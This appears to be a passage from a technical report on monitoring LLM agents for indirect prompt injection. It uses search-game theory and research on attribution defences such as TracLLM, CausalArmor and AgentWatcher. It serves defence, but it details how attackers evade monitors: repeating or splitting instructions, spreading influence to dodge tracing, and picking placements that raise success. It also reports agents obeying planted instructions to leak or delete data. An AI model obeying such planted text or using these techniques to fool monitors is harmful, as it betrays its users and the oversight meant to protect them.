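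If the hint is right with some fixed probability, trusting it fully gives the best average result in both games once that probability exceeds 10%, the chance that ten segments picked at random would include the right one. The reason for caution is an attacker who can make the hint wrong at will. If the monitor trusts the hint fully, such an attacker adds only five inspections to an unlimited search but makes a limited one fail every time.

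### Hints and imperfect detectors

When detection is imperfect, a monitor can't trust a hint completely even if it has unlimited time. It would keep rereading the named segments, since it could always have missed the instruction there, and would never look anywhere else. The best searches read the named segments a few times and then go through the whole text in rounds. With the same 100 segments and a detection rate of 0.8, the formulas of Angelopoulos and colleagues give:

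| What the monitor does with the ten named segments | Hint right | Hint wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the hint | 75.5 | 75.5 |
| Reads them once before the rest | 30.5 | 80.5 |
| Reads them twice before the rest | 12.5 | 90.5 |
| Reads them three times before the rest | 8.9 | 100.5 |

Reading the named segments first is worthwhile if the hint is right more than 10% of the time, as before. Reading them a second time before moving on is worthwhile only if the hint is right at least 36% of the time, and a third time only if it is right at least 74% of the time. These figures assume that the readings are independent. If a second reading would only repeat the mistakes of the first, the monitor should read the named segments once and move on to the rest.

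### Using the agent's action as a hint

When an agent proposes a suspicious action, the operator can look for the part of its context that caused it. Most detectors judge a text by its appearance, which *AttriGuard* (2026) argues is a weakness because attackers can rephrase an instruction or make it resemble an ordinary part of a workflow. Tracing the action to its cause doesn't depend on the text looking suspicious.

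Asking a language model to read the transcript and name the cause is a poor way to get this hint. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that the best accuracy at finding the responsible step on the Who&When benchmark is only about 14%. In the paper's example, a customer's message tricks a support agent into issuing a refund. The agent makes the decision one step before it issues the refund, though the refund step looks like the cause. A more reliable test is to change a step and see whether the outcome changes.

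An action can also have several causes. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) describes an agent whose choice of tool came from a company policy, while the reservation number it entered came from another source. An operator investigating a suspicious payment should therefore trace the account number as well as the decision to pay.

### TracLLM

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, built a system that finds the passages most responsible for a model's output. It works like the game of guessing a number by repeatedly halving the range:

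1. It divides the passages into a few large groups.
2. It gives each group a score for how much its presence raises the probability of the output. The main scoring method adds the groups to the context in several random orders and measures the increase each one brings.
3. It keeps the K groups with the highest scores, cuts each in half and repeats the process until every remaining group is a single passage.

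With 200 passages and K = 5, this takes six rounds of scoring. Testing each passage separately in many combinations would take far longer.

The main tests of TracLLM used Llama-3.1-8B and documents averaging about 10,600 to 18,400 words, split into 100-word passages. Each document contained the same planted instruction five times, and TracLLM selected five passages. Between 94% and 98% of the selected passages contained part of an instruction, and TracLLM found 77% to 84% of all such passages. In a separate test with one planted instruction, it found 93% of such passages. A hint this accurate would easily justify reading the selected passages first.

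TracLLM's running time is harder to justify, at six to eleven minutes per output on a server with four A100 GPUs. A judge could read every passage of these documents one after another in about three to five minutes at GPT-4o's typical speed of 1.5 seconds per check, so a hint from TracLLM would take longer than the search it is meant to replace. TracLLM is more useful when a judge has read everything and found nothing, because it measures a passage's influence and doesn't need to recognise an instruction. Wang and colleagues recommend it for investigations after an attack, where speed matters less.

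A much simpler method gives the model one passage at a time and calculates how likely the output would be with that passage alone. This took four to five seconds, and in the main tests its accuracy was within about a percentage point of TracLLM's. With one planted instruction, it found 84% of the affected passages, compared with TracLLM's 93%. An operator could reasonably start with the simple method and run TracLLM only if that fails.

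### CausalArmor

A system that protects an agent while it works has to be faster. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, trace only privileged actions, such as sending a message, writing a file or transferring money. Searching and reading go ahead unchecked. When the agent proposes a privileged action Y, the system removes one part X of the context C and measures how much less likely the action becomes:

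Δ(X) = log P(Y given C) − log P(Y given C without X).

It does this for the user's request and for each tool result, then divides by the length of the action so that long tool calls don't distort the comparison. If a tool result has more influence than the user's request, the system treats that result as suspicious. Operators can add a margin to make the test stricter.

Suppose the agent would make a payment with probability 0.6. Without the user's request, the probability would be 0.5, and without one email it would be 0.006. The request has an influence of 0.18 and the email 4.6, so the email is almost certainly the reason for the payment.

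A second model then rewrites the suspicious text to remove any instructions, and the agent chooses its action again. The system also deletes the reasoning that the agent wrote after it first read the text. The agent may already have accepted the attacker's request in that reasoning, and can act on it even after the original instruction is gone. Without this deletion, average attack success rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

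On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded at most 0.62% of the time under CausalArmor, compared with 2% to 32% without a defence, depending on the agent and the style of attack. Tasks with no attack took 22% to 30% longer than they did without a defence. PromptArmor, which has a language model check every tool result, was about as secure but made these tasks take 78% to 144% longer. Gemini 3 Pro completed 87% of them under CausalArmor, 77% under PromptArmor and 93% with no defence. Using the agent's behaviour to decide what to check therefore saved time and preserved more useful work than checking everything, with about the same security.

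The wait is short because a smaller model, Gemma-3-12B, scores all the shortened versions of the context in parallel, but this takes more computation. With 50 tool results of 1,000 tokens each, the model would have to process about 2.5 million tokens, or 50 times as many as in one reading of the whole context. A long session would need a lot of hardware to keep the delay short.

Comparing the text with the user's request can also cause false alarms. If the user has asked the agent to follow a README, that file should influence the next command more than the request does. The system would flag the file, and the agent's work would then depend on the second model keeping the legitimate steps. This may explain part of the loss on harmless tasks.

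### AgentWatcher

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gets a hint about where to look from a single reading. It uses a language model's attention weights, which are numbers inside the network that show how strongly each word of its output draws on each earlier word. (These are unrelated to the monitor's attention budget.) The system finds the ten-token stretch that the proposed action draws on most, and keeps it along with the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after. It repeats this to get three separate windows, so the monitor reads at most 630 tokens, however long the context is.

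The monitor is Qwen3-4B, a small model trained further for this task. It receives the three windows, the user's request, the proposed action and rules about what counts as a planted instruction, and explains its decision. On 200 AgentDojo cases with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, attack success fell from 22% to at most 1%, and the agent completed 71% of harmless tasks, compared with 73% without the defence. On six kinds of long text, attack success ranged from 11% to 89% without the defence and was at most 6% with it. Each check took 8.2 seconds on one A100 GPU, so Wang and colleagues recommend running it only before risky actions.

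In a test without the hint, the monitor read the whole context. This made almost no difference on AgentDojo. On the long texts, the hint lowered the average success rate of the simpler of two attacks from about 6% to 3%, while the other attack almost always failed with or without it. Most of the protection therefore came from the monitor and its rules. The hint may help more on even longer texts, where a small monitor is more likely to overlook something.

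How a system divides the text also matters. In the same tests, a method that averaged attention over fixed segments let up to 18% of attacks on long texts succeed. Wang and colleagues blame the fixed boundaries, which can split an instruction between two segments. Any monitor that inspects segments has this problem, and making neighbouring segments overlap would reduce it.

False alarms remain a problem. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 48% of its harmless tasks. In one case, the user wanted to buy a pencil set, and the monitor raised an alarm over an ordinary email asking for a replacement light bulb.

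### Could an attacker mislead the hint?

Tracing has an advantage over detectors that look for suspicious wording. An instruction that doesn't influence the agent won't show up in the trace, but it also does no harm. To evade tracing, an attacker has to influence the agent's action without the planted text being identified as a cause. Wang and colleagues proved that this is impossible with TracLLM under certain conditions. The output must appear exactly when at least one of the planted passages is present, or exactly when all of them are. TracLLM must also calculate each passage's influence score exactly and name at least as many passages as the attacker planted. In practice, influence is a matter of degree and TracLLM only estimates the scores, so the proof is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that tracing will find the planted text.

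An attacker could exploit the gap between a segment's actual and estimated influence. One way is to spread influence so thinly that no single segment stands out. Kim, Parmar and colleagues accept that this is possible in theory but consider it hard to achieve in natural language. In the multi-step attacks they examined, one segment still had most of the influence at the moment of the harmful action. Another way is to repeat the instruction, because removing one segment at a time is a weak test when other copies remain. In the TracLLM experiments with five copies of an instruction, that test found at most 18% of the affected passages.

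An attacker might also tune the text against the tracing model, which usually isn't the model that runs the agent. Kim, Parmar and colleagues advise operators to keep the tracing model's identity secret or to change the model from time to time. Secrecy protects less here than it does for a random draw, because an attacker who identifies the tracing model can use that knowledge until the operator replaces the model.

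The agent's own account of which passages it used is the easiest hint for an attacker to manipulate. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to cite the passages behind an answer, its citations included 54% to 66% of the passages with planted instructions. This fell to between 33% and 40% in tests where the planted text was also designed to influence the citations.

The developers' tests of the other hints are encouraging, but few of them target the tracing itself:

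- **TracLLM.** Wang and colleagues tried 13 known attacks, which succeeded 37% to 93% of the time. After they removed the five passages that TracLLM named, at most 8% succeeded. Other researchers had designed these attacks to fool a model, not to escape a trace.
- **CausalArmor.** In a simulated shop, an attacking model read the conversation and rewrote the product database to suit it. It succeeded 89% of the time against an undefended Gemini 3 Pro and 4% of the time with CausalArmor. The attacker adapted to the conversation, which is easier than adapting to the trace.
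- **AgentWatcher.** Six adaptive attacks succeeded 3% to 9% of the time, compared with 21% to 60% without a defence. Four of them tried to talk the monitor out of raising an alarm. The other two searched automatically for text that influenced the agent and got past the monitor, so they could have stumbled on a weakness in the hint, but nothing directed them towards one.

CausalArmor and AgentWatcher rely completely on their hints. If no tool result has more influence than the user's request, CausalArmor cleans nothing, and AgentWatcher's monitor never sees text outside its three windows. Like the monitor with ten inspections, they are certain to fail when the hint is wrong. Reserving a few inspections for other segments would add little protection, as the 2% in that example shows. A small classifier that reads the whole text would do more, because an attacker would have to evade both the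 classifier and the trace. The operator could then use the hint to choose what to examine first and most carefully, while the classifier still covers the rest.

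## What changes if the instruction is repeated or split?

An attacker who can write to several parts of a text can put the same instruction in many segments, hoping that one copy gets through, or divide it into pieces that look harmless separately. Whether repeating it helps depends on what happens after the monitor raises an alarm.

### What an alarm does

When a detector flags a tool result, the software commonly drops the result or stops the task and asks a person, according to Zhuowen Liu. PromptArmor removes only the suspicious passage and lets the agent read the rest. *No More, No Less* (2026) points out that any instruction PromptArmor misses therefore reaches the agent unchanged. Claude Code's auto mode deletes nothing at this stage. Anthropic's probe adds a warning that the content is suspect before the agent reads it.

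Stopping the agent and deleting the flagged segment give the same protection against a single hidden instruction, as long as the deletion happens before the agent reads the text. The results differ greatly when the text contains several copies of the instruction.

### Ten copies of the same instruction

Suppose a text has ten equal segments. The monitor inspects three at random and catches 80% of the instructions in them. A single copy escapes with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.8, or 76%.

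If the attacker puts a copy in all ten segments, the monitor has three chances to catch one. It misses all three with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. If any alarm stops the agent, the monitor therefore blocks the attack 99.2% of the time. But if an alarm only deletes its own segment, the seven segments the monitor didn't read still contain copies, so the agent is certain to receive the instruction.

Two copies take a little more counting. There are 120 ways to choose three segments out of ten. Of these, 56 include neither copy, 56 include one and 8 include both. The monitor therefore catches neither copy with probability

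(56 + 56 × 0.2 + 8 × 0.2²)/120 = 0.56.

It catches both, which deletion requires, with probability 8 × 0.8²/120, or 4%. The same method gives the other rows:

| Copies | All escape, so the agent continues | At least one remains after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 76% |
| 2 | 56% | 96% |
| 3 | 40% | over 99% |
| 5 | 18% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 100% |

Even if the monitor inspected all ten segments, deleting the copies it found would leave at least one of the ten in the text 89% of the time, assuming its misses were independent.

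Repeating the instruction can still help the attacker when a monitor can stop the agent, if the agent rarely obeys. Suppose each copy that gets through has an independent 10% chance of success. One copy succeeds 7.6% of the time and three copies succeed 10.9% of the time, because the extra chances to persuade the agent outweigh the extra risk of an alarm. If the chance per copy is 85% instead, one copy is best. The gain from repetition at 10% is probably smaller in practice, since an agent that ignores an instruction once is likely to ignore an identical one.

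### Copies on real web pages

Repetition is already common. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,387 planted instructions on 11,722 web pages. One site contained 1,262 copies of an instruction to send the user elsewhere, spread over 359 pages. Another group of instructions, intended to make bots reveal themselves, appeared 598 times on 41 pages, or about 15 times per page.

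Many hidden instructions are nearly identical, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of those that Khodayari and colleagues found. A monitor that catches one copy can therefore search the rest of the text for similar wording and delete every match. This takes far less computation than inspecting each segment with a language model, and against exact copies it makes deletion almost as safe as stopping. An attacker can evade this search by rewording each copy, but that takes more work.

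Identical copies also have a disadvantage for the monitor, because a detector that misses one may miss them all. In the extreme case, the detector catches either every copy it inspects or none. Against a monitor that stops the agent, ten copies then escape 20% of the time instead of 0.8%, still much less than the 76% for a single copy.

### When repetition hides the attack

Some detectors get worse as the number of copies grows. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) studied planted passages that contained false answers rather than instructions. Their system retrieved five passages for each question and gave them to a language model. On 100 questions from the HotpotQA dataset, the attacker's answer appeared in 17 responses with no planted passages, 60 with one and 96 with five.

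They tested two detectors that look for unusual patterns in the passages' retrieval scores, with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless cases. Each detector caught 59 of the 60 responses that contained the attacker's answer when one passage was planted, but none of the 96 when five were planted. Five planted passages could fill all five places, leaving little normal text for them to stand out from. Detection dropped in the same way with another dataset and another model.

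The calculation with ten copies assumes that each copy is as easy to detect as a single copy would be. This may be roughly true for a detector that classifies each segment by its content, but it may not be for one that compares segments with each other. An operator should therefore test a detector with both one copy and several.

Defenders have to delete nearly all the planted text in this setting too. In all 96 HotpotQA cases with five planted passages, at least one of the five could produce the attacker's answer by itself. The count includes responses that mentioned the answer only to reject it, so it overstates how often the model accepted that answer.

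In *SearchInject* (2026), a quarantine step removed 83 of 104 planted instructions from the search results that a model would read, leaving 21. There were no confirmed cases of models obeying these instructions even without the quarantine, so the test doesn't measure how many successful attacks the quarantine would prevent.

### The price of stopping

Stopping the agent at every alarm protects well against copies of an instruction, but it makes false alarms more disruptive. Zhuowen Liu ran detectors on the tool results from 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30% of the results, which would have stopped 69% of the tasks. PIGuard gave its highest suspicion score to a message confirming a password change. The best detectors would have stopped few tasks or none, so the policy is practical with a suitable detector.

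A stranger could also use the policy to disrupt an agent's work, since any text that sets off the monitor halts the task. Website owners already plant instructions to keep bots from copying personal information or to identify automated visitors. An agent that stopped whenever it found such an instruction couldn't use those sites, even if nobody was trying to harm its user.

A reasonable compromise is to discard everything from the source that triggered the alarm and continue with the rest. If all ten copies are on one web page, dropping that page removes them all. An attacker who can post on several sites could still get a copy through, so the operator may prefer to stop when the task involves actions such as payments.

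The effect of a warning depends on how the agent interprets it. If it makes the agent suspicious of similar text everywhere, one warning can protect against every copy of the instruction. If the agent distrusts only the flagged passage, the other copies are as dangerous as they would be if that passage had been deleted.

### An instruction in two pieces

If an attacker splits one instruction across two segments and the agent needs both pieces to follow it, catching either piece defeats the attack. This is true whether the alarm stops the agent or only deletes that segment.

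If each piece is as easy to detect as the whole instruction, the calculation is the same as for two copies when any alarm stops the agent. Both pieces survive 56% of the time, compared with 76% for the undivided instruction. Splitting has given the monitor a second chance. If the detection rate falls to 0.2 for each piece, both survive with probability

(56 + 56 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.8²)/120 = 0.88.

The two strategies are equally good for the attacker when the detection rate per piece is about 0.42, roughly half the rate for the whole instruction. So if the agent obeys a split instruction as often as a whole one, splitting helps the attacker only if each piece is much harder to detect than the whole. Cutting the instruction into more pieces helps only if the new pieces are even harder to detect. With ten pieces, all needed and each with a detection rate of 0.2, the instruction survives only 51%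 of the time.

The agent also has to put the pieces together. Even with a detection rate of 0.2 per piece, the attacker gains from splitting only if the agent follows the split instruction at least 86% as often as the whole one.

### Do agents put the pieces together?

Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Inject*, tested this on seven models working with email, GitHub and Slack. They ran each model on 81 cases, pairing each of nine ordinary tasks with nine harmful goals. The goals involved leaking data, damaging someone's reputation or deleting something. An attack counted as successful only if the agent's actions achieved the goal.

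An automated attacker could revise each attack after watching the agent respond, with up to 129 runs per case. In the main test, the attacker divided the instruction into two fragments within about 8,000 tokens of other text. The comparison used the same automated search but kept the instruction whole and added no extra text. A further test put the fragments in separate tool results. These are the success rates:

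| Model | Whole instruction | Fragments in one text | Fragments in separate tool results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.8% | 58.0% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.9% | 65.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1.2% | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 9.9% | 71.6% | 3.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 54.3% | 61.7% | 85.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 37.0% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 23.5% | 72.8% | 33.3% |
| Average | 32.8% | 61.4% | 40.7% |

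Agents can reassemble a split instruction, and several models obeyed it far more often when it was split than when it was whole. But another attack that kept the instruction whole succeeded 84% of the time against Ministral and 67% against GPT-4.1, better than the fragments in one text did against either. GPT-5.6-Luna resisted nearly every attack.

The extra text alone doesn't explain the gains. On the four models where fragments had helped most, whole instructions surrounded by 8,000 tokens of text succeeded 25% of the time, while fragments succeeded 75% of the time. Success also depended heavily on adapting the fragments to the target, and those that weren't adapted succeeded only 5.1% of the time on average. Adapting them meant watching the agent through a hundred attempts, which few real attackers could do.

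Lee and colleagues also removed one fragment from attacks that had worked. Between 0% and 29% still succeeded, depending on the model and the setting. The agent therefore usually needs both pieces, as assumed, but a single piece sometimes reveals enough. Agents also finished the user's own task in about half the cases, so a user might not notice the attack.

Dahal and Xiong found much less evidence of models combining information. They planted passages meant to produce a false answer only when combined with a genuine passage. A small Llama model gave the attacker's answer to 27 of 311 questions, but only 7 of those answers required both passages. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, none did. The planted passages contained false evidence rather than fragments of an instruction, which may explain the difference.

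The higher follow rates in *Divide and Inject* can make splitting the better choice for an attacker. With its averages in the ten-segment example, a whole instruction would succeed 25% of the time (0.328 × 0.76), and fragments would succeed 35% of the time even if each were as detectable as the whole. If the detection rate per fragment were 0.2, they would succeed 54% of the time. With GPT-4.1, which obeys both forms about equally, splitting helps the attacker only if the fragments are harder to detect. Lee and colleagues leave tests against stronger defences to future work, so we don't yet know how detectable such fragments are.

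### Searching for several objects

Search theorists have studied both how to find any one of several objects and how to find all of them. A monitor that stops the agent needs to find only one copy of the instruction, while a monitor that deletes copies one at a time has to find them all.

Lidbetter (2013), in *Search games with multiple hidden objects*, solved the game in which the searcher must find every object, there is at most one in each box, and a search never misses. With h objects in n equal boxes, the expected number of searches is

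h(n + 1)/(h + 1).

Finding the first object in a random search takes an average of (n + 1)/(h + 1). For ten segments, this gives:

| Copies | Inspections to find the first | Inspections to find them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

The second column is for a searcher who knows how many objects there are and can stop after finding the last. A monitor doesn't have this count, so it has to read all ten segments to rule out any remaining objects.

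When boxes take different times to search, the hider chooses each set of boxes with probability proportional to the product of their search times. Suppose three segments take one, two and three seconds to read, and an attacker puts a copy of the instruction in two of them. The products for the three possible pairs are 2, 3 and 6, so the attacker chooses the two longest segments 55% of the time. The monitor starts with a pair chosen with the same probabilities and needs 5.5 seconds on average to find both copies, only slightly less than the six seconds it takes to read everything.

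In this game, finding one object doesn't help the searcher find the others, because the hider's choice leaves the remaining objects optimally hidden. Real attackers who reuse the same wording reveal more than this ideal hider would. In his later review, Lidbetter lists two open questions, which are how to solve the same game when detection is imperfect and how to search for only some of the objects.

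A segment may also contain more than one copy of the instruction. *Searching for Multiple Objects in Multiple Locations* (Lidbetter and Lin, 2017) studies a game where opening a box reveals only one of the objects inside, so the searcher has to spend more effort opening it again until it is empty. A monitor that removes the first instruction it finds in a segment should likewise check the remaining text for others.

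The closest game to deletion with a limited budget is the caching game in *The solution to an open problem for a caching game* (2015). A hider buries several objects at different depths, and the searcher can dig only a certain total distance. The searcher wins only by finding every object, and can sometimes do better by changing the plan after finding one.

Bahamondes and Dahan instead count the items that inspectors miss in their smuggling game. In the example with ten copies, the monitor misses 7.6 on average instead of ten, which would be a 24% improvement for smuggled goods. But it may not help at all against copies of one instruction, since the agent needs only one. Their measure is better suited to several unrelated instructions from different attackers, where each success does separate damage.

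### Reading segments together

If an instruction is split across two segments and neither piece looks suspicious, a monitor that judges each segment separately will miss both, however many it inspects. It has to read the two pieces together, but random inspection often fails to select both. A monitor that inspects three of ten segments at random has a 7% chance of selecting both pieces (8 of the 120 possible choices). With seven inspections, the chance is still only 47%.

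How the monitor draws segments also starts to matter. With systematic sampling, it may never inspect some pairs of segments together, and an attacker who knew the order of the segments could put the pieces of the instruction in such a pair. The monitor should therefore shuffle the segments before each draw.

Checking every pair of segments would take too long. A text of 200 segments has 19,900 pairs, so a judge that takes 1.5 seconds per pair would need more than eight hours to check them one after another. Reading a much larger portion at once is faster, but Liu and colleagues found that most detectors miss more instructions as segments get larger.

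The pieces of a split instruction can also arrive in different tool results. A monitor that checks each result only once, as it arrives, never reads the pieces together. It could do so by rereading all the earlier results whenever a new one arrives, but with 50 results of equal length, it would read about 25 times as much text.

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PISanitizer*, developed a faster way to examine a whole text. They tell a separate language model to follow any instructions in the text, then remove the words that most influence the first token of its answer. This takes about 1.8 seconds for a text of several thousand tokens, and it reduced the success rate of ordinary attacks to nearly zero. But the method gives extra weight to runs of neighbouring words, since a planted instruction is usually in one place, so an instruction split into widely separated pieces might be harder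 to find.

Waiting until the agent proposes a risky action may be the most practical approach. The monitor then needs one joint reading for each such action instead of one for each tool result, and it can use the action to decide what to read. CausalArmor, by Kim, Parmar and colleagues, uses a test that removes one part of the context at a time. This test is weak against a repeated instruction but should work better against a split one. If the agent needs both pieces, removing either makes the action much less likely, so both should stand out.

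## Do people, attackers and language models hide and search as the theory predicts?

The inspection plans in the earlier sections protect against an attacker who always finds the best hiding place. Few people play hide-and-seek that well. In experiments, players favour certain places, and an opponent who knows which ones can do better than the equilibrium predicts. A monitor could exploit attackers in the same way if real attackers have such habits and keep them.

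### Four boxes in a row

In the 1990s, Ariel Rubinstein, Amos Tversky and Dana Heller asked people to play a game with four boxes in a row, marked A, B, A and A. A hider puts a prize in one box, and a seeker opens one box. Both know the labels and the order. At equilibrium, both players choose each box a quarter of the time, and the seeker finds the prize 25% of the time. The labels shouldn't matter, because they don't affect what anyone wins.

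Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Fatal Attraction*, reanalysed this experiment together with five variants, in which the B was sometimes in another position or the boxes had numbers instead of letters. They lined up the boxes that played the same role in each variant and pooled the results:

| | End A | B | Middle A | Other end A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game, 53 hiders | 9% | 36% | 40% | 15% |
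| Original game, 62 seekers | 13% | 31% | 45% | 11% |
| All six games, 624 hiders | 22% | 21% | 37% | 21% |
| All six games, 560 seekers | 18% | 21% | 46% | 15% |

Both hiders and seekers favored the middle A, seekers even more than hiders. With the choices made in the original game, a seeker finds the prize 32% of the time. The hiders could have kept this to 25% by choosing at random, and the seekers could have raised it to 40% by always opening the middle A.

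In two of the variants, the hidden object was a mine that the seeker wanted to avoid. In those two, hiders chose the way seekers did in the other games.

### Thinking a few steps ahead

Rubinstein and his colleagues concluded that the players were avoiding the ends of the row without much strategic thought. Crawford and Iriberri argue that people do think strategically, but stop after a few steps. Their explanation starts with an imaginary naive player who is drawn to the conspicuous boxes, which are the B and especially the two ends. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to this naive player, a level-2 player the best reply to level 1, and so on:

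| Level | Where the hider hides | Where the seeker looks | Estimated share of players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Middle A | Either end | 19% |
| 2 | B or middle A | Middle A | 32% |
| 3 | Anywhere except middle A | B or middle A | 24% |
| 4 | Either end | Anywhere except middle A | 25% |

Seekers chose the middle A more often than hiders did because all the level-2 seekers look there, and level 2 is the largest group.

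Crawford and Iriberri's model has enough adjustable parameters to fit many patterns, and some rival explanations fit these data slightly better. They prefer their model partly because it predicted first choices well in a different game studied by Barry O'Neill. Wolff (2017), in *On the Salience-Based Level-k Model*, ran four experiments to measure which choices people find conspicuous, and found that the model didn't explain behaviour with any of these measurements. Other critics argued in 2014 that the model doesn't carry over to other games. Crawford (2018) answers them in *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*.

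This dispute matters for a monitor because a web page has no equivalent of the box marked B. Unless a theory can predict which places attackers will find inconspicuous, the operator has to observe where they hide instructions. The experiments also recorded people's first attempts at an unfamiliar game, while an attacker can practise.

### Where people plant instructions on the web

The largest survey of real hiding places is the one by Khodayari and colleagues, who searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other databases. The 15,387 instructions they found were in these parts of a site:

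| Location | Instructions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers, technical information sent before the page | 7,887 | 51% |
| Ordinary page elements, such as paragraphs | 4,608 | 30% |
| Structured data for search engines and other programs | 1,996 | 13% |
| Comments in the page's code | 675 | 4% |
| Page titles and other metadata | 221 | 1% |

Browsers don't normally display most of these locations. Khodayari and colleagues could confirm that only 236 of the instructions in ordinary page elements were visible to a person. Of these, 69% were at the top left of the page, in its header, and hardly any were in sidebars or footers. Web authors therefore don't seem to share the volunteers' preference for the middle.

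Most of these cases don't fit the monitor's game, though. Site operators planted 78% of the instructions on their own sites, often to disrupt or identify bots, and only about 1% came from users, for example in comments. The people who planted the instructions hid them from human readers, and nothing suggests that they were trying to avoid a monitor. A stranger who can only post a comment can't change a site's headers, and an agent may never receive the headers because software that extracts a page's text usually discards them.

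The proportions also depend on where the researchers looked. About 45% of the instructions in the main web archive were in headers, compared with about 75% of those from the other two databases. The researchers searched for 3,963 known phrases, so they would miss instructions in unfamiliar wording, most other languages or images. They also couldn't search pages behind a login or find instructions that a site shows only to AI agents.

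Some of these habits last. Of the pages that had an instruction in October 2025 and an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained one in the earlier copy. But this figure makes instructions seem more permanent than they are, because it excludes pages that had lost theirs by October 2025. When the researchers revisited the pages in January 2026, about a third of the instructions in ordinary page elements were gone, or at least no longer appeared to an automated browser.

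Google searched several monthly editions of the same archive and published its results in April 2026. Most of the attempts it found looked like pranks, experiments or efforts to promote a business, and few used the advanced methods that security researchers had published. Malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects attacks to become more sophisticated. Google didn't report where on the page the instructions were.

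### Hidden text in résumés

Job applicants have a clearer reason to deceive the reader. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ and flagged 2,030, about 1%, for hidden text. In more than 90% of these, the hidden text was only extra material such as lists of skills, with no instruction to the model. That leaves roughly 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, with what this report calls a hidden instruction.

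The applicants who wrote instructions used readable sentences, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found no text that a computer had optimised to manipulate a model. In the longer-running of the two datasets, the share of résumés with hidden text was between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in late 2025. They suspect that applicants became more cautious as employers learned about the practice.

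The study covers a single company and doesn't report where on the page the text was. It also covers only text that people can't see, so it doesn't measure how many applicants put instructions in plain view. Lin's search of research papers recorded the wording of the hidden messages but not their positions. A monitor therefore can't learn from any of these surveys how attackers divide their instructions between the front, middle and end of a document.

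### Can a language model choose a good hiding place?

Attackers may let a language model choose where to hide an instruction. To test this, Guo and colleagues kept the instruction's wording fixed and had GPT-5.4 rank the possible hiding places separately for each task. They compared its choices with a single list used for every task, which ranked kinds of source by how often attacks there had succeeded in earlier tests and always put the end of a text first. They call this list a "frequency prior", but it is based on past success rates, not on how often attackers use a place.

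With one try on tool-use tasks, the list succeeded 53% of the time and GPT-5.4 succeeded 42% of the time, but the test had only 24 cases, so the gap could be chance. GPT-5.4 did better than the list on office work for some numbers of tries, and the two were about equal on coding. An advanced model's judgement was therefore not reliably better than a simple record of what had worked.

That record can help an attacker choose where to hide an instruction. On tasks that weren't used to build the list, moving a fixed instruction from a random kind of source to the highest-ranked one available raised its success rate from 39% to 77%. With new attacker goals, the same move raised the rate from 26% to 35%. Guo and colleagues also trained a small model to write attacks. On new goals, it succeeded 37% of the time when it chose its own hiding places and 63% when they were chosen using the list. After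 further training that included placement, the model succeeded 59% of the time with its own choices.

Nobody was searching for the instructions in these tests, so the tests measure only how well a model can guess where an agent will follow them, which is one part of hiding well. An attacker who always followed the list would be easy to catch, because the monitor could look in the same place every time. The result also gives operators reason to base their plan on measured follow rates, which are safer than asking a model which segments are most dangerous.

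### Can a language model choose at random?

Evidence suggests that a language model monitor would be bad at picking which segments to inspect, even if it were told the inspection probabilities. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) found that weaker models tend to make predictable choices whatever the prompt. Stronger models randomise more, especially when the prompt tells them that choosing uniformly is the equilibrium. Against weaker opponents, though, even strong models stopped randomising and exploited the opponent's patterns. An attacker might take advantage of this by planting a series of obvious decoys in one place and then hiding the real instruction elsewhere.

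A lopsided version of Matching Pennies, which *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) also uses, is a harder test because the equilibrium probabilities aren't all 50%. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, gave models this game and found that the models' behaviour diverged. When they described almost the same game differently, the models became far less likely to look for the game-theory solution. Instead, the models tried to work out what the opponent would expect them to do, which made their choices chaotic. This resembles the step-by-step reasoning that Crawford and Iriberri attribute to people.

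Attackers could exploit a monitor that chose segments predictably. In the code change with three segments, a model that always picked the most likely segment would inspect the end every time, and an attacker who noticed could succeed 85% of the time instead of 52%. Ordinary software should therefore draw the segments at random and hand them to the model.

### Exploit the habit or play safe?

If attackers do have a favourite hiding place, the monitor can inspect it more often than the equilibrium plan requires. As an illustration, take a document with four equal segments. The monitor can inspect one and always catches an instruction there, and attackers divide their instructions between the segments as the 624 volunteers divided their prizes. Their favourite segment then holds 37% of the instructions. The table shows how often the monitor catches an instruction under three plans:

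| Monitor's plan | Attackers keep their habit | Attackers learn the plan and avoid the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a segment at random | 25% | 25% |
| Inspect the favourite half the time, otherwise choose at random | 31% | 12.5% |
| Always inspect the favourite | 37% | 0% |

Choosing at random is safe but gains nothing from the attackers' habit. The mixture in the second row gains about 6 percentage points if the habit continues and loses 12.5 if attackers adapt. Always inspecting the favourite doubles both the gain and the loss. Both strategies beat choosing at random on average only if more than about 68% of attackers keep to the habit, but the mixture loses less if the operator is wrong about that.

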